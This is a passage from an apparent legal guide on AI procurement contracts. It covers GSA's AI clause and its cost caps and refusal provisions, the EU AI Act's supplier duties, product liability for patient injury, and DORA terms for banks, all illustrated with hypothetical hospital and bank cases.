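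The June draft capped the cost at a percentage of the contract's value. The contracting officer would set the percentage when awarding the contract. Letson and colleagues called the lack of a set percentage "a critical open issue". If the officer had chosen 10% and the software company's GSA contract were worth $20 million across many customers, the cap would have been $2.0 million, so the company could still have owed all $0.7 million for this one hospital. With a $2.0 million contract, the cap would have been $0.2 million.

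The final text sets the cap at 25% of the affected order. The software company would owe at most $0.5 million and the hospital would bear the other $0.2 million. This is much easier to price than the June version, because the company knows the most it could owe when it accepts the order. FedScoop describes the cap as applying to decommissioning costs after any termination for cause, without mentioning the Unbiased AI Principles, most of which GSA had removed.

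The cap probably does not limit everything the hospital could claim. After terminating for cause, a government buyer can often recover the extra cost of buying a replacement, which is separate from the cost of removing the old product. If a replacement costs $0.3 million more, the software company could owe $0.8 million in total.

The software company can then try to recover from the developer. If the developer accepted the reporting duty but capped its liability at the previous year's fees of $300,000, the company would bear the remaining $500,000. If the developer supplied the model on standard terms without any duty to report, the company would probably bear the full $800,000. GSA's cap limits what the software company owes the hospital but does not increase the developer's share. The company has to negotiate that separately, ideally with a higher cap for losses that the developer causes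 by withholding a required report.

### Can a vendor's safety policy limit a civilian agency?

The March draft also gave the government a licence to use the AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". Under the draft, the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the contractor's or service provider's "discretionary policies". Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* notes that GSA released the March draft soon after the government's break with Anthropic over similar terms for the military. Letson and colleagues report that GSA had first circulated a draft in January, so the dispute cannot explain the whole clause.

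The draft would have affected refusals differently depending on their source. It would have overridden bans in a provider's terms of use for the government, and would apparently have required the provider to remove or adjust any separate filter that enforced a discretionary policy. But the draft stated that the rule did not require anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights, so an agency could have removed a provider's written restrictions and still received a refusal that came from the model's training.

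The government has good reasons to want such a rule. Officials, unlike a software company's policy team, answer to courts and Congress for how they use information. A public health agency studying a dangerous infection may need answers that a filter designed for the general public blocks. A provider could also change its policy halfway through a contract.

But a safety policy can reflect what a product can do reliably, and a lawful use may still be a bad one. For example, a doctor at the veterans' hospital could lawfully ask for a diagnosis, even though OpenAI does not intend its services for that. If OpenAI treated this as a breach of its terms and cut off the software company, the March clause would not have restored access, because OpenAI had not agreed to the clause. The software company would have been required to give the hospital an answer that OpenAI did not allow it to provide.

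The draft also required contractors to report changes that decreased "safety guardrails or behavioral constraints impacting lawful usage". This requirement can be consistent with the ban on refusals if the government wanted safeguards but also wanted to decide when they applied. An exception process would have made that clearer. The agency could request a specific use in writing, the developer could state the risks, and the two could agree on a filter setting for trained staff.

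In June GSA limited its licence to the work described in the contract and the product's commercially available features. Law firms disagree about whether it also dropped the ban on refusals. Pullin and colleagues say it did, while Letson and colleagues list the ban among the provisions that remained largely unchanged. Even if the ban survived, the narrower licence would have weakened it, because a contractor could have argued that the government had bought the commercial product with its usual filters.

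Under the final text, contractors are to make "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model to answer factual questions accurately and objectively. An agency might argue that an overcautious filter fails this standard, but a contractor with a documented medical or security reason for the filter should have a strong answer. The clause still overrides conflicting terms of use. An agency can also respond more simply to a model that refuses too much by using its right to suspend, then buying another model. Switching would take time and money, but the developer could keep its safety policy.

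### Getting the developer to accept the duties

The software company can use flow-down clauses, subcontractors' attestations and records of its due diligence to show compliance, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Legal 500 adds that a company can support an attestation with existing assurance materials, such as an authorisation from FedRAMP, the federal programme that vets the security of cloud services. These documents are easier to get than a negotiated contract because a large developer can give the same ones to every customer.

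A security certificate does not require the developer to report when something changes, so the software company needs a separate contract term for that, with shorter deadlines than the government's. If the developer has 72 hours to report an intrusion and the software company's own 72 hours run from the same discovery, the company might not learn of the intrusion until its own report is due. Requiring the developer to report within 24 hours would leave the company two days. For model changes, the company could ask for thirty days' notice and the right to keep the old version until it has finished its tests.

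The software company also needs the developer's help with less obvious disclosures. Contractors must state whether a covered model has been modified at a foreign government's request or to comply with foreign requirements. If the developer changed its model to satisfy European law, it may be the only company that can answer accurately. The software company should not guess, because a reckless answer could expose it to a claim under the False Claims Act.

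If the developer refuses all of this, the software company could run an open-weight model on its own servers. The model's developer would then receive no patient data, so the software company would not have to flow the data rules down to it. That developer also could not change the installed model without the software company's involvement, so there would be no silent updates. The software company would have to secure the servers and detect and report intrusions itself. It would also need to check the model's origin, because GSA's exemption from flow-down of its foreign-control rules covers fully open models, whose training code and data are public, but not models whose weights alone are public.

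## European law: duties that a contract cannot hand over

GSA's clause binds a model developer only if the developer agrees to it, but European Union (EU) legislation applies to some suppliers without their agreement. The AI Act requires suppliers to help companies that build high-risk systems, and the new Product Liability Directive lets an injured person sue the maker of a defective component. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) specifies terms that banks must include in their technology contracts. Under all three laws, a company that pays a supplier to do the work still holds the duty itself.

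Suppose the software company sells its summary tool to a hospital in Lyon. The tool also warns doctors about drug interactions, so EU law probably treats it as a medical device that an independent body must assess before sale. The tool would then be high-risk under the AI Act, and the software company would be its provider, even though the company is American.

### The written agreement with suppliers

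Article 25(4), as it appears in the European Commission's *Article 25*, requires the provider of a high-risk system to make a written agreement with any third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process used in it, and places the same duty on the supplier. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added the words "AI model" in July 2026, so a developer can't argue that a model falls outside the list.

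The help must reflect the "generally acknowledged state of the art", but the Act does not list what a supplier has to provide. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, works through the provider's duties one at a time. For the tool in Lyon, the requests might be:

| Provider's duty | What the software company could ask for |
|---|---|
| Risk management | The model's known failures, such as dropped allergies |
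| Data governance | The origin of the patients' notes used for fine-tuning |
| Accuracy and cybersecurity | Test results and the developer's security measures |
| Record-keeping | Which version of the model produced each summary |
| Monitoring after sale | Warnings about updates and faults at other customers |

Schnurr sees some value in the vague wording, because it lets companies adapt their agreements to the product. But he warns that suppliers may withhold their products from high-risk uses, including medical ones, if the duty seems uncertain or excessive. His paper belongs to a series that received input from Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in light duties for suppliers. The warning is still plausible, since a developer with thousands of low-risk customers loses little by turning away one maker of hospital software.

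The Act exempts suppliers that make tools, services, processes or components available to the public under a free and open-source licence. The software company therefore needs no agreement with the makers of a free programming library, but has to do its own checks on the library. The exemption does not cover general-purpose models. If the company ran an open-weight model on its own servers, it would not have to pass GSA's data rules on to the developer. In Europe, however, it would still need a written agreement with that developer, which may be unaware of the company. A licence with thorough documentation might be enough, though no authority has confirmed this.

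Schnurr describes a similar problem with AI agents that search the web while they work. The search provider may never learn that a high-risk system is using its service, and free services are usually not open-source. He leaves open whether such services might be exempt. The software company can avoid the problem by limiting its tool to the drug database the company licenses.

Buying the model through a cloud company creates a different gap, because the software company's agreement is then with the cloud company, which may know little about how the developer tested the model. The agreement should name the company that will answer questions about the model, and the cloud company should get the developer's promise before making its own.

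A developer can object that the documents contain trade secrets. Article 25(5) protects these, but it refers only to paragraphs 2 and 3, so it does not literally apply to the written agreement in paragraph 4. Schnurr points to recital 88, part of the Act's preamble, for the principle that helping a provider should not compromise the supplier's trade secrets. A recital helps courts interpret a law but does not override its articles. Trade secrets are a better reason for helping in a way that protects them than for refusing to help. The developer could run the company's 200 test notes itself and report the errors, or show its records to an independent assessor under a duty of confidentiality.

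### When another company takes over as provider

A company can also become a provider by changing the purpose of someone else's system. Suppose the software company had built its medical tool from an office assistant that another vendor sold for drafting emails. The software company would become the provider of the resulting high-risk system, and the vendor would no longer be its provider.

Under Article 25(2), the original vendor must still cooperate closely with the new provider. The Omnibus specified that this includes, where relevant, technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. The vendor has no such duty at all if it has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, which it could do with one sentence in its terms.

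The opt-out applies only to Article 25(2). A model developer cannot use it to avoid the written agreement that Article 25(4) requires, but the developer can refuse to sell for high-risk uses. A customer that ignored the refusal would break its contract, and if the customer had concealed its use, an authority would have little reason to fine the developer for failing to sign an agreement with it.

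The same rule could also put a duty on the software company. If the hospital changed the company's simple summary tool so that it recommended drug doses, the hospital could become the provider, and the company would have to cooperate with it. A company that does not want that duty should exclude high-risk changes in its terms.

The Act gives contracts some effect when a company only puts its name on someone else's high-risk system. That company becomes the provider "without prejudice to contractual arrangements" that allocate the obligations otherwise, so the two companies can divide the work between them. The arrangement probably would not protect the company whose name is on the product if its partner did nothing.

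### Information that model developers owe without a contract

Article 53(1)(b) requires the developer of a general-purpose model to give information to companies that build, or intend to build, the model into their systems. This duty and the duty to publish a training-content summary already apply to models released since August 2025. The duty to give information does not depend on a contract. If the software company buys a model through a cloud company, the developer owes the software company the information directly, even though privity would prevent the software company from suing the developer on the cloud contract.

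The information must help the integrator comply with its own obligations under the Act and understand what the model can and cannot do. The minimum set by Annex XII includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable-use policy, architecture, input and output formats, and the type and origin of its training data, but the annex does not mention medical test results.

A developer could therefore supply everything on the list and still refuse to tell the software company how often the model misses allergies. The company could reply that the list is a minimum, and that it cannot meet its own duty on accuracy without that figure. The company's reading fits the article's stated purpose better, but the developer could respond that the company can run its own medical tests on the model.

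Developers of free and open-source models with public weights do not have to provide the information required by Article 53(1)(b) unless their models pose systemic risk, the Act's category for the most advanced models. Exempt developers are still subject to the written-agreement requirement in Article 25(4).

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models includes a documentation form (the law firm Sidley hosts a copy). Some entries are for companies that integrate the model, and others are for authorities, which must request them through the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. One permitted reason for a request is to assess a high-risk system that another company built on the model. A French authority could therefore see details of the model that the software company had never received. That would help the authority judge the tool, but not help the company prepare its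 own documentation before selling it.

Developers that signed the code's transparency chapter also agreed to answer integrators' requests for additional information, normally within fourteen days. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so an integrator that wants the same commitment from either company has to negotiate it.

### From which date a refusal breaks the Act

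The Omnibus delayed Article 25, along with the other rules on high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) emphasises that these dates apply whether or not technical standards are ready. A supplier that refuses a written agreement today is not breaking Article 25(4), though a model developer may already be breaking Article 53.

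The rules for medical devices could still become lighter. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must identify where existing product laws give equivalent protection, and it may then limit parts of the AI Act, including Article 25, for those products.

Systems already on the market when the rules take effect are exempt until their design changes significantly. How long the exemption lasts therefore depends partly on suppliers. If the developer retires its model in 2029, the software company has to build in a replacement, which may be a significant change. If so, the company would need written agreements and a full assessment just as its supplier is leaving. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed, so a public hospital could not rely on the old version indefinitely.

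The company should prepare for this in contracts it signs now. A three-year contract starting in January 2027 runs past August 2028. It could require the developer to sign an Article 25(4) agreement by February 2028, and let the company leave without charge if the developer does not. That would leave six months, enough for the ten weeks of testing but perhaps not for a new outside assessment.

### If the supplier still refuses

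The software company remains the provider even if its supplier will not cooperate. It must document how it built the tool, including how it used models that others trained. If the independent assessor finds the documentation inadequate, it can withhold the certificate that the company needs to sell the tool lawfully.

The company can fill some gaps itself by testing the model on thousands of notes and recording its errors, but it cannot learn from those tests where the developer got the training data or what changes the developer plans. If the developer stops sharing information after the tool is on sale, the company must decide whether the tool still complies. If the company has reason to think it does not, it must correct, withdraw, disable or recall the tool.

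The AI Act contains no excuse like impracticability for a company whose supplier fails it. Impracticability would also be a weak excuse for breaking the company's promise to the hospital, because the EU published the Act in July 2024, and a company that signed a contract after that knew it would need its suppliers' help.

#### Fines

*Article 99* lists the breaches that can lead to a fine. The original list did not mention Article 25, but the Omnibus added the "obligations of providers and operators pursuant to Article 25(2) and (4)". The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. A small software company with a turnover of €20 million would risk at most €0.6 million, while a developer with a turnover of €20 billion would risk up to €600 million.

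The new wording clearly covers model developers, because the Act uses "provider" for companies that develop general-purpose models as well as AI systems. Whether it covers other suppliers is less clear. The Act defines operators as providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors, and a data vendor or a company that only rents out chips may be none of these. Such a supplier could breach Article 25(4) by refusing the written agreement and still avoid this fine, while the software company could be fined for the same missing agreement.

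An authority should take account of who caused the breach, because Article 99 requires it to consider how responsible the company was and whether it acted intentionally or negligently. The software company should therefore keep its requests, the supplier's answers and a record of the other suppliers it approached.

#### Complaints and the Commission's powers

Article 89 lets a company that builds on a general-purpose model complain to the European Commission about the model's developer. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), published on 31 July, covers breaches of Articles 53 to 55. The company has to explain why it qualifies and give enough information to support its claim. The Commission handles complaints confidentially but does not accept anonymous ones.

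A complaint about a refusal to sign the written agreement takes a different route, because that duty comes from Article 25. According to Springlex's *Article 85 Right to lodge a complaint with a market surveillance authority*, any person or company may complain to the relevant market surveillance authority about any breach of the Act. This route also covers data vendors and cloud companies. A software company whose model developer does not respond might need both routes, one for the missing information and one for the missing agreement.

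The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, order a developer to comply and impose fines. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office sent its first binding requests for information on 29 August. One set concerned the safety and security of models, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content. As Mondaq describes them, neither set concerned information that developers had withheld from integrators.

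Safety incidents have remained a priority. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported on 24 November that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about them. An integrator's complaint about missing documents may have to wait behind these cases.

Complaining also carries a commercial risk. The Act protects individual whistleblowers but does not stop a developer from using an ordinary thirty-day notice clause to drop a customer that complains. Confidential handling by the Commission helps, but a developer with few customers in French hospitals might guess who complained. A company that cannot replace its model should find a second one before it complains.

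An integrator might also go to court. In *Muñoz v Frumar* (2002), the EU's Court of Justice held that a grape trader had to be able to enforce the EU's quality rules against a competitor in a civil court. An integrator could argue that it should likewise be able to enforce Article 25(4) against its supplier. But a judge can order a company to hand over a document more easily than to negotiate an agreement whose contents the Act does not fix.

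#### Model terms

Standard terms would reduce that difficulty. Under Article 25(4), the AI Office "may develop and recommend" voluntary terms, and it must publish free of charge any it recommends. It had apparently published none by late November 2026. The Commission announced in December 2025 that it would prepare guidelines during 2026 on responsibilities along the value chain, according to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025).

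Existing templates cover parts of the problem. On 5 March 2025, the EU's network of public buyers published clauses for buying high-risk AI, according to Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses*. They are not binding, and they cover the contract between the hospital and the software company. SCL's *EU AI Act Contractual Clauses* (2024), a private set of terms, includes a section on providers' own suppliers. Either set could be a useful starting point, but a large developer has no obligation to accept it.

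### Liability to an injured patient

Patients can claim compensation under the new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), but not under the AI Act. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. The 1985 directive still governs earlier products.

The new directive makes manufacturers strictly liable and counts software as a product, including software used over the internet. The summary tool is therefore a product, and the model behind it can be a component. A patient can claim for injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. The hospital cannot claim its own business losses under the directive, so it still depends on its contract with the software company to recover them.

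The directive does not treat information as a product, so a developer might argue that a faulty summary is only information. In *VI v Krone* (2021), decided under the old directive, a newspaper column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The Court of Justice held that this advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The argument should be weaker for the tool than for the newspaper, because the defect would be in how the software processed the patient's notes.

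#### Who the patient can sue

The patient can sue the software company, the model developer, or both, and needs no contract with the developer. The developer is liable if its component was defective and made the tool defective. If both companies are liable, the patient can recover the full amount from either, as the unofficial guide Agent Liability EU explains. Article 15 of the directive prevents a company from using a contract to exclude or limit its liability to the injured person, so the developer's liability cap is no defence.

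That protection does not extend to the software company. Suppose a patient wins €2.0 million because an update made the tool omit a penicillin allergy, and the software company pays. The directive lets the company seek recourse from the developer under national law, but the contract between them may limit how much it recovers. If the contract caps the developer's liability at the previous year's fees of €300,000, the software company bears the other €1.7 million.

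If the patient sued the developer first, the result might be the same, because a developer with an indemnity like OpenAI's could pay the patient and then try to recover the whole €2.0 million from the software company. The company could argue that an indemnity should not cover the developer's own defect, and some national laws would support that argument. German courts, for instance, often refuse to enforce standard terms that exclude liability for a contract's essential duties, even between businesses. The company should negotiate an exception to both the cap and the indemnity for injuries that the model causes.

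The directive lets a company agree not to recover its losses from a supplier that is a micro or small enterprise. A large maker of patient-record systems that builds the summary tool into its own product can make this agreement with the software company, if that company is small enough. The patient can still sue either of them.

#### How a supplier's refusal affects the claim

A developer that refuses to show its test results to the software company may still have to disclose them to a patient who sues. Once a claimant makes a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The order covers only evidence at that defendant's disposal, so a patient who wants the developer's tests has good reason to sue the developer as well as the software company.

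The missing information can also weaken the software company's defence in court. A court presumes that a product is defective if it broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. If the company sold the tool without the tests the AI Act required, because its supplier would not help, the patient could rely on that breach to invoke the presumption. The company may still rebut the presumption with its own tests, which is another reason to run them.

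The developer has a defence if the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the manufacturer's instructions. It might argue that the omission happened because the software company had told the model to keep every summary under 100 words. The company would want records showing that the same instructions worked before the update.

A manufacturer remains responsible for updates within its control, including any failure to provide those that safety requires. If the developer withdraws, the software company may no longer be able to correct the model, and it could argue that the missing update was outside its control. That argument would be weak if the company had kept the tool running after learning of the fault, because it could have switched the tool off.

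### DORA and the bank's exit plan

DORA has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial companies in the EU since January 2025. Suppose a bank in Frankfurt buys the software company's new tool for scoring loan applicants. DORA's broad definition of technology services covers the tool, and would also cover access to a model over an API. Under Article 28, the bank remains fully responsible for meeting its obligations, whatever it outsources.

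Articles 28 to 30 then tell the bank what to arrange:

| Subject | What DORA requires |
|---|---|
| Termination | A right to leave for a significant breach, evidence of weak security, changes that could affect the service, or an obstacle to effective supervision of the bank |
| Dependence | An assessment before signing of how easily the bank could replace the supplier |
| All contracts | Terms on service quality, the location and return of data, help during incidents, and notice periods |
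| Critical or important functions | Access, inspection and audit for the bank, its appointed inspector and its regulator |
| Leaving a critical supplier | A documented and tested exit plan, and a contractual transition period during which the supplier continues the service |

If lending decisions are a critical function, the bank needs all of these terms. The right to terminate for weak security is broader than the right under general law. The charterers of the *Hong Kong Fir* had to show that the shipowner's breach defeated the contract's purpose, while a bank with DORA's terms could terminate on evidence that its supplier manages security badly.

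DORA places these duties on the bank, so a supplier can still refuse them. The bank then has to choose another supplier or keep the function in-house. EU authorities directly oversee only the suppliers they designate as critical. In November 2025 they designated the first 19, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

#### Do large suppliers accept these terms?

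There is reasonable evidence that the large cloud companies accept the terms European financial rules require. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer financial customers contract terms that address DORA. European banking guidelines have required audit rights for critical outsourcing since 2019, so the companies had time to adapt. The Collaborative Cloud Audit Group, a group of European financial institutions, has also audited large cloud companies jointly, which is better evidence than a published clause. A cloud company that refused would risk losing nearly all of Europe's banks as customers.

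If an inspection would affect other customers' rights, DORA allows the parties to agree on another form of assurance. Banks can also share an audit or use independent certificates, but under the detailed rules they cannot rely on certificates alone indefinitely for critical functions.

There is less evidence about model developers. The yearly auditor's report available under OpenAI's standard agreement falls short of DORA's inspection right, so a bank would have to negotiate for more or buy the model through a cloud company. A cloud company can open its own data centre to the bank, but it probably cannot let an inspector examine how Anthropic tests Claude unless Anthropic has agreed.

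#### Testing the way out

An exit plan has to identify alternatives and explain how the bank would move its data and keep working. The EU Data Act's switching rules may help with the data, but they do not provide a second model that scores applicants acceptably. The bank could run its current model and a rival on past applications, compare their decisions, and then use the rival at one branch for a week. It should also check that enough staff can still assess applications by hand.

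The transition period helps only if the supplier can continue the service. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within hours of the government's order, a clause promising six more months of service would not have given a German bank lawful access. A second model that the bank had already tested, or a manual process, would have helped. The transition period is more useful in an ordinary commercial withdrawal, such as OpenAI's plan to leave Cursor, because the supplier can still provide the service.

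The software company has to obtain matching terms from its developer before promising them to the bank. If the bank's contract requires a six-month transition and the developer may leave after thirty days, the software company must cover the other five months. It can keep a tested replacement ready and include the cost in its price.

DORA does not cover the hospital in Lyon, though the hospital could copy the contract terms that DORA requires. The hospital would have less bargaining power than a bank, because every EU bank with a critical function has to ask for much the same rights, while a developer that rejects one hospital's audit clause can still sell to others.
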